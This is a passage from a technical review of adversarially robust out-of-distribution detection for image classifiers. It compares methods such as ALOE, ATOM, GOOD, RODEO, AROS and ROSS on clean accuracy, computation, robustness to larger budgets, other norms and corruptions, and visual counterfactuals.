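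| Ordinary | 51.67% | 91.61% | 81.72% | 71.89% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.47% | 98.54% | 56.49% | 87.73% |
| ADV (no outliers) | 66.99% | 87.23% | 85.47% | 71.77% |
| AOE (clean outliers) | 10.46% | 97.76% | 60.00% | 84.57% |
| ALOE (attacked outliers) | 5.47% | 98.34% | 61.99% | 83.72% |

When training used no outliers, attacking the labelled images made the CIFAR-10 detector accept 15 percentage points more of the clean OOD images. With clean outliers, the increase was only 6 points, and attacking the outliers as well removed most of it. On CIFAR-100, however, attacking the outliers made clean detection slightly worse. ALOE lost 4.0 points of AUROC there, about 3.2 of which had already been lost when training attacked only the labelled images. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

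On clean inputs, ALOE detects outliers slightly less well than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and clearly less well on CIFAR-100. Compared with an ordinary classifier, it detects them much better on both datasets and loses classification accuracy only on CIFAR-100.

At a budget of 8/255, that advantage disappears for the hardest OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and unattacked CIFAR-100 images as the test, *RODEO* reports AUROCs between 75.6% and 82.0% for ALOE, ATD and RODEO. All three fall below the roughly 85% that ordinary, undefended networks scored on the same pair in experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues and by Hein and colleagues. The exact gaps mean little because the networks differ between papers. ATD does much better on OOD images that are less similar to CIFAR-10.

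ATOM also trains at 8/255 but attacks only outliers, and it shows no such loss. Its clean FPR on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower than that of the version that mined the same pool without attacks. So at large budgets, the loss again seems to come from attacking in-distribution images. But without that attack in training, ATOM failed when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked in-distribution images at test time.

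ATD can avoid losing accuracy because it leaves the labelling to a separate classifier. If that classifier is an ordinary one, ATD doesn't protect it from attacks, so a user who also needs correct labels under attack still has to use a robust classifier and accept its lower accuracy.

### Outliers that belong to the classes

Photographs collected at random can include members of the training classes, and these affect confidence more than accuracy. Suppose the labelled data contain a dog with weight a in the loss, and the outlier pool contains an almost identical dog with weight b. The network has to give both dogs nearly the same output, so it minimises

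$$-a\log p_{\text{dog}}\;-\;\frac{b}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

The minimum is at

$$p_{\text{dog}}=\frac{a+b/K}{a+b}$$

and each of the other classes gets (b/K)/(a+b). With ten classes and equal weights, the dog class gets 55% and each of the others gets 5%. The label is still correct, but the confidence has fallen from nearly 100% to 55%, which may be no higher than the confidence on a picture of a goat. If the outlier dog has nine times the weight, the dog class gets 19% and the others 9%. The label is correct even then, though a small error could now change it.

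In this calculation, overlapping outliers hurt detection long before they hurt accuracy. ACET's results with photographs fit this pattern. Its average confidence on CIFAR-10 test images was 23 points lower than the ordinary network's, while its accuracy was less than one point lower. Accuracy is more likely to fall on unusual images of known classes, because the correct class has only a small lead on those images. This may be one reason outlier exposure loses accuracy under covariate shift.

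A network with an extra class for outliers, such as ATOM's, has less protection. The outlier dog shifts probability to that one class instead of spreading it over ten. Once b exceeds a, the extra class has the highest probability and the detector may reject the dog.

### GOOD's quantile rule

Training on attacked outliers makes the conflict worse, because the detector must also give low confidence to every image near the unlabelled dog. Bitterwolf and colleagues added a setting to GOOD that controls how many of the outliers this requirement applies to, so their experiments show the trade-off directly.

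GOOD computes, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit of the network can take when the pixels vary within the budget, which gives an upper limit on the confidence that no allowed change can exceed. Its loss for an outlier x is

$$L(x;\varepsilon)=\log\!\Big(\frac{u_\varepsilon(x)^2}{2}+1\Big)$$

where u_ε(x) is the upper limit on the largest difference between any two logits within the budget ε. When ε is zero, it is just the difference on the clean image. If the limit is zero, all logits are equal throughout the neighbourhood and the loss is at its minimum.

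With a batch of 128 outliers and a share of 80%, one training step applies the rule as follows:

1. Compute L(x; ε) for each outlier, using the full budget.
2. Sort the outliers from the lowest loss to the highest.
3. Keep the full-budget loss for the 102 easiest outliers.
4. For the other 26, use the clean loss L(x; 0) instead.

ATOM skips its hardest candidates, while GOOD still trains on them but doesn't require low confidence in their neighbourhood. Late in training on CIFAR-10, the hard group in a sample batch included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes.

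The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01. The AUROC values use CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. The guaranteed AUROC is a computed lower bound on the AUROC under any attack on the OOD images within that budget.

| Share of outliers with the full-budget loss | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 88.5% | 90.3% | 11.8% |
| 40% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 24.8% |
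| 60% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 34.9% |
| 80% | 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 81.7% | 49.6% |
| 95% | 90.4% | 80.3% | 50.8% |
| 100% | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.2% |

Accuracy stays within two points throughout and shows no downward trend, as expected from the calculation with the dogs. Clean AUROC falls by 23 points, and each point added to the guarantee lowers it much more towards the end. Covering the easiest 60% of the outliers lowers clean AUROC by 4.3 points and adds 34.9 points to the guarantee. Covering the last 5% lowers clean AUROC by another 10.3 points and adds only 3.4 to the guarantee.

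Bitterwolf and colleagues consider 80% arguably the best compromise. Clean detection at that share is still slightly better than the ordinary network's 84.3%, but at 90% it is worse. Even the strongest guarantee, 54.2%, is barely above chance, so on this pair of datasets a user gives up good clean detection and gets little guaranteed robustness in return.

The loss of clean detection seems to come from the overlap between the outlier pool and the training data, not from the guarantee itself. On SVHN, where few images in the pool resemble the training data, GOOD with a share of 100% had a clean AUROC of about 99% or higher on every OOD dataset. Its accuracy was 96.3%, above the ordinary network's 95.5%.

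On MNIST, the full guarantee (GOOD at 100%) even improved clean detection. Handwritten letters are hard to tell from digits, and the training outliers included no letters. The clean AUROC on letters was 88.0% for ordinary training, 92.7% for outlier exposure, 95.9% for ACET and 99.0% for GOOD at 100%. GOOD's average confidence was 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, while ACET's confidence on letters was 75.0%. The full guarantee lowered accuracy by 0.7 points at a budget of 0.3.

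Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein later proposed ProoD, which puts the guarantee in a separate discriminator and combines its output with that of a classifier. They claim that this provides the guarantees with almost no loss of performance. This is plausible for accuracy and for detection on unattacked inputs, because the classifier's logits no longer have to stay within strict limits. But the claim does not cover the strength of the guarantee, which could still be weak.

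### Counting the extra computation

Training time depends mostly on the number of forward and backward passes through the network. Each PGD step of an attack needs one of each to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the weight update needs one more of each.

At a budget of 1/255, each of the 64 labelled images and 128 outliers in an ALOE batch needs two passes for the attack and one for the update:

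$$(64+128)\times(2+1)=576$$

ALOE takes three times as much computation as outlier exposure, which needs 192 passes for the same batch, and nine times as much as ordinary training, which needs 64. At a budget of 8/255, ALOE's rule for choosing the number of steps gives nine, and the total rises to 1,920 passes, ten times as many as outlier exposure. A larger budget also reduces accuracy more.

Measured training times suggest that such counts are roughly right. ACET attacked only half of the outliers in the ATOM experiments. It made 512 passes per batch, 2.7 times as many as outlier exposure, and took 3.4 times as long to train.

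The original ACET took 40 attack steps on each noise image, so it made 42 passes per labelled image, compared with 2 for CEDA. This is about half the compute of 40-step adversarial training on all the images, because ACET does not attack the labelled ones.

GOOD needs no search, since calculating the upper and lower limits takes about as much work as two ordinary passes. One labelled image and one outlier therefore take about 3 passes. However, training collapses to uniform predictions if the guarantee is introduced too quickly, so Bitterwolf and colleagues phased it in slowly. They trained GOOD for 900 epochs on CIFAR-10, starting from a network already trained with CEDA, and trained ACET for 100. The extra epochs offset most of the computation GOOD saves on each step. Over the whole of training, GOOD used about 2,700 passes per labelled image, plus about 840 if the CEDA network had the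 usual 420 epochs, compared with about 4,000 for ACET and 840 for outlier exposure.

After training, a confidence-based detector such as ACET, ALOE or GOOD runs as fast as an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. A separate discriminator adds computation for every image, attacked or not.

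## Does the robustness extend to attacks and outliers not used in training?

Training on attacked outliers lowers a network's confidence only around the images used, and only for changes within the range that the training attack searches. A real attacker may make larger changes, limit their size under a different norm, or blur the image instead. The image may also show something unlike any of the training outliers.

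### A larger budget

The two-pixel network that illustrated ACET shows how abruptly protection can end. Its confidence stays at 33% for every image within 0.3 of the mid-grey outlier. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can reach the image (0.1, 0.1), where the logits are −1, −1 and 2 and the confidence is 91%. A trained network's confidence may rise more gradually just outside the training budget, but the loss does not require this.

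In the ALOE paper, Chen and colleagues report results at four budgets. The table gives AUROC with both in-distribution and OOD inputs attacked.

| Budget | Outlier exposure, GTSRB | Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10 | ADV, CIFAR-10 | AOE, CIFAR-10 | ALOE, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 96.09% | 25.13% | 66.73% | 78.39% | 91.26% |
| 2/255 | 83.06% | 5.99% | 56.01% | 66.92% | 83.26% |
| 3/255 | 68.62% | 1.52% | 49.88% | 54.43% | 73.46% |
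| 4/255 | 66.91% | 1.48% | 48.02% | 59.16% | 75.52% |

ALOE's score falls by 18 points as the attack budget grows from 1/255 to 3/255, then rises by two points at 4/255. For a single fixed network, the true worst-case score can't rise, because an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can make every change allowed at 3/255.

The most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues trained a new ALOE network for each budget. They don't say so, but their rule for the number of attack steps in training depends on the budget, which would make little sense if they trained only once. The results also fit this explanation. On both datasets, only methods that attack images during training ever score higher at a larger budget. These are ALOE and AOE on CIFAR-10, and ADV on GTSRB, which rises from 80.85% to 81.17%. With one training run per network, a difference of two points could easily be due to chance.

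The test attack may also have been too short at the largest budget. It always took ten steps of one brightness level each. At 4/255, the allowed range for each pixel value is eight levels wide, so a value that starts at the wrong edge needs eight of the ten steps to cross it. The results for outlier exposure on GTSRB also suggest that the attack was too short. Outlier exposure lost 13 points when the budget rose to 2/255 and another 14 at 3/255, but less than two at 4/255.

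If this reading is right, the table shows how hard it is to train for a larger budget, but doesn't test networks on attacks larger than those they trained on. Even when trained at a budget of 4/255, ALOE accepted 82.53% of OOD images attacked at that budget on CIFAR-10 (at 95% TPR). It did much better on traffic signs, with an AUROC of 89.52% and an FPR of 16.10% at the same budget.

Botschen and colleagues did test beyond their training budget, but only with a one-step attack.

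### A different norm

An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value in a CIFAR image change by eight brightness levels. The allowed changes form a box in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Each face of the box is 8/255, or 0.031, from the centre. A corner, where every value changes by the full amount, is much further away:

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows any change within a box centred on the original image, and an L2 budget allows any change within a ball with the same centre. The ball fits inside the box only if its radius is at most 8/255, or about 0.031, and it covers the box only if its radius is at least 1.74. So robustness to every L∞ change of up to 8/255 guarantees robustness to L2 changes only up to 0.031.

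The guarantee is more useful from L2 to L∞. RATIO trains on outliers with an L2 budget of 1. A detector that resisted every such change would also resist every L∞ change of up to 1/√3072, or about 4.6 brightness levels. But the L2 ball of radius 1 also extends far outside the L∞ box of eight levels. A change of L2 length 1 in a random direction moves about 250 of an image's 3,072 values by more than eight levels.

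Training might still give more protection than this geometry guarantees, depending on how the network spreads its sensitivity over the pixels. For example, two networks might both give an outlier a probability of 10% for each of ten classes. In the first, the gap between one logit and the other nine changes with all 3,072 pixel values, at a slope of 0.02 each. In the second, it changes with only 12 pixel values, at a slope of 5 each. The table shows the highest confidence an attack can produce if both networks are treated as linear.

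| Attack | Sensitivity spread over 3,072 values | Sensitivity concentrated in 12 values |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, budget 8/255 | 43% | 42% |
| L2, budget 1 | 25% | Almost 100% |

The L2 attack on the second network moves each of the 12 values by about 74 levels, which would look like a few coloured specks. An L∞ attack can't make such a change, so training against L∞ attacks doesn't favour the first solution over the second.

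The main published tests don't show how closely trained detectors resemble either network, because none measures whether robustness to L∞ attacks transfers to L2 attacks, or the reverse. The tests of ALOE, ATOM, RODEO and AROS use L∞ attacks. Augustin and colleagues tested RATIO's detection with L2 attacks, at the same budget its outlier training used.

### Fog, blur and other corruptions

Some changes to an image exceed any small perturbation budget, but a viewer still sees the same picture. For example, brightening an image by 30 levels changes its pixels by almost four times ATOM's L∞ budget.

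In the ATOM paper, Chen and colleagues tested the detector against image corruptions, which its training did not include. They applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption at five levels of severity, giving 75 corrupted versions of every OOD image. The attacker runs them all through the detector and submits the one with the lowest OOD score. This black-box attack requires the detector's outputs but not its weights. A second attack starts from that version and adds PGD at 8/255. The in-distribution test images stayed clean.

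The table gives the share of OOD images accepted at 95% TPR, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, corrupted + PGD | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted + PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 56.25% | 99.99% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| ACET | 66.93% | 96.88% | 99.53% | 99.71% |
| Attacks, random outliers | 42.28% | 65.17% | 99.70% | 99.80% |
| Mining, no attacks | 30.58% | 99.99% | 98.17% | 100.00% |
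| ATOM | 25.26% | 38.89% | 93.15% | 93.44% |
| ATOM with ImageNet-RC | 16.17% | 18.35% | 57.79% | 58.49% |

Chen and colleagues claim that ATOM generalises "surprisingly well" to corruptions it never saw. The claim is fair for CIFAR-10, where ATOM accepted less than half as many corrupted images as outlier exposure, but hard to defend for CIFAR-100, where it accepted 93% of them. That was the lowest rate of any method, but the best earlier method, which measures distances between features, was close behind at 95.92%. ATOM did better on AUROC for CIFAR-100, scoring 71.96% compared with 54.19% for ACET, so it still ranked many corrupted images correctly, but a deployed detector with a fixed threshold would have let nearly all of them through.

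The test is harsh because the attacker has 75 attempts. If a detector accepted each corrupted version with a probability of 3.5%, independently of the others, it would accept at least one version of 93% of the images. In practice, the results for versions of the same image aren't independent, and ATOM already accepts 32.30% of clean OOD images on CIFAR-100, so its rate for a single corruption is probably well above 3.5%, though it may be well below 93%.

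The ablations raise a more basic doubt about whether the robustness comes from training on attacks. On CIFAR-10, mining outliers without attacking any of them lowered the FPR on corrupted images to 30.58%, and adding attacks lowered it by only another five points. ACET, which attacks random outliers, did worse than ordinary outlier exposure. With a different type of network the order reversed, at 35.78% for ACET and 56.00% for outlier exposure, so attacks during training have no consistent effect here. With ImageNet-RC as the outlier pool, SOFL, which trains several reject classes on unattacked outliers, accepted 22.30% of corrupted images, compared with 53.85% for ACET.

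Most of ATOM's resistance to corruptions seems to come from its choice of outliers. Training on attacked outliers becomes essential only when the attacker adds PGD to the corruption. In that case, leaving the attacks out of training raises the FPR on CIFAR-10 from 30.58% to 99.99%.

A detector can also resist each kind of change separately and fail against both together. With house numbers (SVHN) as the in-distribution data, ATOM accepted 5.47% of corrupted OOD images and 7.02% of those attacked with PGD, but 96.33% of those with both changes. The two-pixel example suggests that this happens because training flattens the network's output around ordinary photographs, while a foggy photograph may lie far outside those flat regions, where PGD again has a steep slope to climb. When Chen and colleagues kept the same training attack but replaced the Tiny Images outliers with ImageNet-RC, the combined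 attack succeeded on only 7.30% of the images.

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (the AROS paper) measures the typical effect of a corruption instead of the worst of 75. It uses the same 15 corruption types, applying one at a time to both in-distribution and OOD images. The table gives AUROC. VOS and CATEX are recent detectors that don't train against attacks.

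| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | JPEG compression | Mean of 15 corruptions | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, mean of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 87.9% | 56.2% | 77.0% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 55.3% |
| CATEX | 88.3% | 62.4% | 58.3% | 82.4% | 74.9% | 61.0% |
| ATOM | 94.2% | 57.3% | 55.3% | 80.8% | 70.7% | 51.5% |
| ALOE | 78.8% | 54.5% | 56.3% | 82.1% | 71.5% | 54.3% |
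| ATD | 82.0% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 82.9% | 73.7% | 55.1% |
| RODEO | 75.6% | 58.6% | 57.8% | 79.5% | 71.0% | 55.9% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 84.3% | 84.0% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 67.9% |

The four detectors that train on attacked outliers, from ATOM to RODEO, average between 70.7% and 73.7% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The two undefended detectors score 72.5% and 74.9%. Defence against PGD therefore did not help against corruptions, which agrees with ATOM's ablations.

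AROS is the exception, and its lead comes mostly from Gaussian noise, fog and low contrast. On JPEG compression it does no better than ATD. Some of the other detectors' results are odd. Shot noise is also random pixel noise, but ATOM scored 75.5% on it and only 57.3% on Gaussian noise, and ALOE, ATD and RODEO show similar gaps. (The paper also describes AROS's improvement as being from 72.5% to 81.8%, which overlooks CATEX's 74.9%.)

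### Other kinds of OOD image

Even without an attack, detectors receive OOD images that differ from their training outliers. Researchers often divide these into near-OOD and far-OOD images. Near-OOD images look like the in-distribution images but show other classes, as CIFAR-100 images do for a CIFAR-10 network. Far-OOD images, such as photos of house numbers, also differ in appearance and are usually easier to reject.

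This ordering is less reliable under attack. The next table lists AUROC from the AROS paper for CIFAR-10 networks when both in-distribution and OOD images are attacked with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| OOD inputs, attacked | ALOE | ATD | RODEO | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 37.1% | 37.8% | 80.1% |
| SVHN | 26.6% | 39.0% | 38.2% | 86.4% |
| Places365 | 21.9% | 59.8% | 70.2% | 83.5% |
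| iSUN | 49.5% | 65.9% | 78.7% | 81.2% |

Under attack, RODEO does no better on house numbers than on CIFAR-100, although house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. Without an attack, it scored 83.0% on house numbers and 75.6% on CIFAR-100. ATD does no better on house numbers under attack, even though house-number images were used to choose its final discriminator. Both detectors do much better on scenes.

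One possible explanation is that robustness depends on whether an OOD image resembles the training outliers, rather than on how far it is from the in-distribution data. RODEO's outliers are altered photographs, and ATD's are photographs of food. AROS uses neither, and its scores for the four datasets differ by only about six points. (For CIFAR-100 networks, the same paper gives ALOE and ATD exactly the same scores on LSUN and iSUN as for CIFAR-10 networks, almost certainly a copying error, so the CIFAR-10 figures are safer to use.)

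ATOM's results on SVHN support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues trained it with ordinary photographs as the outliers. Under PGD attack, it accepted none of the cropped LSUN scenes and 0.25% of iSUN, but 28.81% of the close-up surfaces in Textures. ACET accepted 0.09% of the cropped scenes and 64.57% of the textures. The problem barely shows in clean tests, where ATOM accepted 0.41% of the textures and ACET 2.55%.

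For networks trained on ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4/255, the older methods failed on all five kinds of OOD image tested. Across the five, RODEO scored between 15.0% and 19.4%, and AROS between 68.1% and 75.3%.

Open-set recognition tests detectors on outliers that are even closer to the in-distribution images. Experimenters split the classes of one dataset at random, train on 60% of them, and use the rest as OOD inputs, so the images come from the same source and differ only in what they show. Each cell gives AUROC without and with the 1,000-step attack. ADNI is a collection of medical brain images.

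| Dataset split into known and unknown classes | ATD | RODEO | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.7% → 56.5% | 97.2% → 85.0% | 94.4% → 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.0% → 32.4% | 79.6% → 62.7% | 78.8% → 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.5% → 36.1% | 64.1% → 35.3% | 67.0% → 58.2% |
| ADNI | 68.3% → 33.9% | 75.5% → 24.6% | 80.9% → 61.7% |

ATD can't separate the known classes from the unknown ones on either CIFAR dataset, even without an attack, so adversarial training has no detection ability to protect. Its training outliers included no examples of such fine distinctions.

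RODEO's 62.7% on the CIFAR-10 split is surprisingly high, given its 37.8% when the OOD images come from CIFAR-100. RODEO uses related class names to make outliers, which may explain the gap. If the known classes include cats and the unknown ones include dogs, RODEO is likely to choose "dog", and the detector may then train on generated dogs before it is tested on real ones, so the unknown classes wouldn't be entirely new to it. RODEO loses its advantage on CIFAR-100, which has many more possible unknown classes, and on ADNI, which has categories that a general image generator is unlikely to draw well.

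### Re-tests with stronger attacks

A detector can also fail against an attack that stays within the training budget but searches better, or that targets images the original test did not attack. Chen and colleagues retested their own method (ATOM) and ACET using attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. Under the combined attack, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell modestly, from 86.71% to 83.56% for ATOM and from 53.71% to 51.35% for ACET. On SVHN, ATOM's AUROC fell from 49.52% to 35.32%.

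Later papers found much larger drops. The table compares the attacked AUROC the developers reported on CIFAR-10 with the results of two re-tests. Both re-tests used 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255 on in-distribution and OOD images. The AROS column is the average over that paper's five OOD datasets.

| Detector | Developers' test | Re-test in *RODEO* | Re-test in the AROS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 88.94% (8/255, OOD images only) | 5.0% | 3.1% |
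| ALOE | 91.26% (1/255, both) | 24.4% | 33.0% |
| ATD | 69.3% (8/255, both) | 69.1% | 54.0% |
| RODEO | 69.5% (8/255, both) | — | 62.0% |

*RODEO* lists 5.0% for ALOE and 24.4% for ATOM, but the two entries look swapped, so this report's table reverses them. The AROS paper's scores for ALOE on four of the nine OOD datasets in that average add up to 138, so the average would be above 15% even if ALOE scored zero on the other five. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also found ATOM much weaker than ALOE.

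The extra steps explain little of ATOM's collapse. The re-tests attack in-distribution images, where ATOM was already known to be weak. ATD had already faced a two-sided attack of 100 steps, and raising that to 1,000 changed its score by 0.2 points. Each step in these tests is also very small (2.5 times the budget divided by 1,000, or 0.02 of a brightness level), so the extra steps make the search finer without letting it travel further.

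The lower scores for ATD and RODEO in the last column come mainly from harder OOD images. The average includes CIFAR-100 and house numbers, while ATD's original average included easy cases such as handwritten digits.

ALOE's result is harder to interpret because its attack budget increased eightfold. A fairer comparison is at 4/255, where Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 42.2% for ALOE and Chen and colleagues reported 75.52%. For AOE, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 55.9%, close to the original 59.16%. ALOE's advantage over AOE at this budget therefore did not replicate, though the two teams used different OOD datasets and attacks.

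These re-tests aren't fully independent of each other. *RODEO* shares authors with both the ATD and AROS papers, and some of its results reappear unchanged in the AROS paper. Each of the three papers also introduces a new method that does better than the ones it retests.

Changing the attack's search algorithm affected scores less than changing its target. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AROS scored 80.1% under PGD, 78.9% under AutoAttack and 76.4% under Adaptive AutoAttack, a version that adjusts its search to the defence. RODEO scored 37.8%, 35.9% and 32.3% under the same three attacks. No single algorithm always finds the most damaging change to an image. In novelty detection on brain scans, RODEO's AUROC was higher under AutoAttack (70.5%) than under PGD (68.4%), although AutoAttack is supposed to be stronger.

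AROS needs particularly careful testing. Its stability layer shrinks small differences between embeddings, which also shrinks the gradient that an attack uses to change the pixels. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so it can work with small gradients, but when a gradient is tiny, rounding errors can determine its sign. An attacker could avoid the layer by pushing the embedding of an OOD image directly towards that of a familiar one. Corrupting an image doesn't involve gradients, so AROS's good results on corrupted images suggest that at least part of its robustness is real.

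### Smoothing the score at test time

Stoica and colleagues avoid the choice of a training attack altogether. Their 2026 method, ROSS, needs no retraining and works with an existing classifier and any detection score that is higher for familiar images. It processes each test image as follows:

1. Make N copies of the image and add different Gaussian noise to each.
2. Compute the detection score of every copy.
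3. Take the median of the scores, S_med.
4. Measure how much the scores vary, using the median distance from S_med. This is σ_med.
5. Combine the two into a final score.

The median helps because PGD often finds a narrow peak in the score. Noise moves many of the copies off the peak, and as long as fewer than half remain there, the median reflects scores off the peak. The variation among the copies' scores can also help identify outliers. Stoica and colleagues argue that a network's scores are stable around familiar images and erratic around unfamiliar ones.

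The final score is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}}=\min(S_{95},S_{\text{med}})+\max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\Big)$$

where S₉₅ is the value that 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed, and λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. Suppose S₉₅ is 0.6 and λ is 0.1. A familiar image with a median of 0.9 and a variation of 0.02 gets a final score of 2.4. An OOD image with the same median but a variation of 0.15 gets only 1.1. A third image with a median of 0.3 keeps that score however stable it is, because the bonus applies only above S₉₅. Without this condition, the method would reward OOD images that the network rejects consistently.

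On clean images, the variation is a much weaker clue than the median. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on six OOD datasets, the average AUROC was 83.73% using the median alone and 70.45% using the variation alone. The variation did slightly better than the median on house numbers (78.22% compared with 76.30%) but much worse on textures (61.08% compared with 84.66%).

Stoica and colleagues attribute the one-sided robustness of earlier test-time methods to how those methods alter the input. ODIN raises the network's confidence, and PRO lowers it. ROSS uses random noise, which favours neither direction. Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS resists both attacks that raise the score and attacks that lower it, and that it outperforms earlier methods by up to 40 points of AUROC.

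Stoica and colleagues attribute this resistance partly to ROSS computing no gradients. This is a weak argument because an attacker can still compute them. An attack designed for ROSS could average the gradients over many noisy copies and look for a broad region of high scores instead of a narrow peak. They themselves call the resistance empirical, so it has the same limitation as a high score against PGD.

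ROSS also has drawbacks. More noise makes the detector more robust but worse on clean images, much as a larger training budget does. With 25 copies of each test image, the number in one of the paper's illustrations, ROSS needs 25 passes through the network per image, whereas a detector such as ALOE needs one.

ROSS works with any score, so a user could apply it to a network already trained on attacked outliers, but the benefits of the two defences may not add up. ACET and ALOE train the output to be flat around outliers, while ROSS relies on it being unstable there. On such a network, the scores of an OOD image might vary less than those of a familiar one. The bonus would then favour the OOD image whenever an attack lifted its median above S₉₅.

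## Why do some of these classifiers produce recognisable image changes?

An attack on a detector normally searches for a change too small to see. If larger changes are allowed, the same search can show what makes a network confident. For some networks it adds recognisable features such as ears, wheels or antlers, while for others it only makes the image grainy.

Networks of the first kind have perceptually aligned gradients, which means that following the gradient of a class's probability makes the image look more like that class to people. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, write that this process usually makes the image grainy with a standard network, but makes it resemble the target class with an adversarially trained one. They also found aligned gradients under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier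 robust by averaging its output over noisy copies of the input. Alignment therefore doesn't require attacked outliers, although these may improve it.

### Why robustness changes the picture

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network chooses between "cat" and "dog" for a photograph of a dog. An attacker can add two patterns, one that viewers see as pointed ears and one that is only fine grain. The patterns are at right angles to each other and each has an L2 length of 1. With an amount s of ears and t of grain, the cat logit minus the dog logit is

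$$g=-4+a\,s+b\,t$$

where a and b are the network's sensitivities to the two patterns. Within an L2 budget of ε, the best attack mixes ears and grain in the ratio a to b, and raises g to −4 + ε√(a² + b²).

| Network | a (ears) | b (grain) | Budget | Ears added | Grain added | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 30 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Almost 100% |
| Adversarially trained | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 30% |
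| Adversarially trained | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 91% |

The attack on the plain network adds almost only grain, because grain is ten times as effective as ears. Adding 0.25 of grain is enough to make the plain network classify a dog as a cat, so adversarial training penalises sensitivity to grain. Once this sensitivity, b, is small, the attack has to add ears and needs a larger budget to succeed.

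This calculation concerns a labelled photograph. Near a picture of a chair, the adversarially trained network may still be very sensitive to grain, because its training attacked no chairs. Training on attacked outliers penalises high confidence there too. Ideally, the network then calls the chair a cat only after the attack has drawn much of a cat. (The numbers are invented, and a real network's sensitivities vary from image to image.)

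### Making a visual counterfactual

Augustin and colleagues used this idea to explain the decisions of networks trained with RATIO, which attacks both labelled images and outliers. They define the visual counterfactual of an image x for a target class t as

$$x^{(t)}=\underset{z\in[0,1]^d,\;\|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;p_t(z)$$

This is the valid image within the budget to which the classifier gives the highest probability of class t. One of their examples is a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog that all the compared networks misclassify. The procedure is:

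1. Choose "dog" as the target class and an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. Run 500 steps of an improved PGD to raise the probability of "dog".
3. Look at the resulting image and note the network's confidence.
4. Repeat with larger budgets, up to 3.
5. Do the same for the wrong class the network originally chose, to see what would strengthen the mistake.

A budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each value by 2.3 brightness levels, and a budget of 3 changes each by 13.8. The search reaches very high confidence immediately on a plain network and adds only fine noise, while on the robust networks features of the target class appear, often by a budget of 1.

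The search may miss the maximum because finding it exactly is computationally intractable in general. The image therefore shows one change that raises the network's confidence, and there may be others.

### How good were RATIO's pictures?

Augustin and colleagues compared RATIO with ordinary training, outlier exposure, ACET, adversarial training and JEM-0, a classifier that also learns to generate images. They started from OOD images and from in-distribution test images that every network misclassified. For the OOD images, the target was the class to which the network already assigned the highest probability.

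| Dataset | Largest L2 budget | Result by inspection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | RATIO and adversarial training similar; JEM-0 has many artefacts |
| SVHN | 3 | RATIO has fewer artefacts than adversarial training at the same labelled-image budget |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | Worse pictures overall; RATIO often better than adversarial training |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 21 | No clear winner |

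These are judgements by eye, and the paper reports no image-quality score or test with independent viewers. To avoid selecting only good examples, it also shows 48 random images from the 70 CIFAR-10 test images that every network misclassified, and 48 from the 199 such images in SVHN. Neither set is typical, and many of the SVHN images are mislabelled.

The SVHN comparison is the best evidence in the paper that attacked outliers improve the images. With a budget of 0.25 for labelled images, RATIO and adversarial training had similar accuracy under attack, but adversarial training produced many more artefacts. ACET also produced better digits than adversarial training at this budget, although it was much less accurate under attack. Adversarial training can also produce good images without outliers. With a budget of 0.5, it did well on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 it matched the RATIO network trained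 at 0.25.

Augustin and colleagues rescaled each network's logits so that its confidence matched its accuracy on held-out in-distribution images as closely as possible. On the unaltered OOD test datasets, the CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained at 0.5 then had an average confidence of 55.8%, compared with 33.9% for the RATIO network. When they attacked pictures from Tiny Images with growing budgets, the adversarially trained network became confident before class features were visible, while RATIO's confidence rose more gradually.

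The gradual rise in confidence is partly due to RATIO's training. Its training outliers came from Tiny Images, as did the attacked pictures, although the network had not seen those pictures before. RATIO was also trained to give low confidence within a distance of 1 from each outlier, so its behaviour at budgets above 1 is more informative.

### Can confidence rise without class features?

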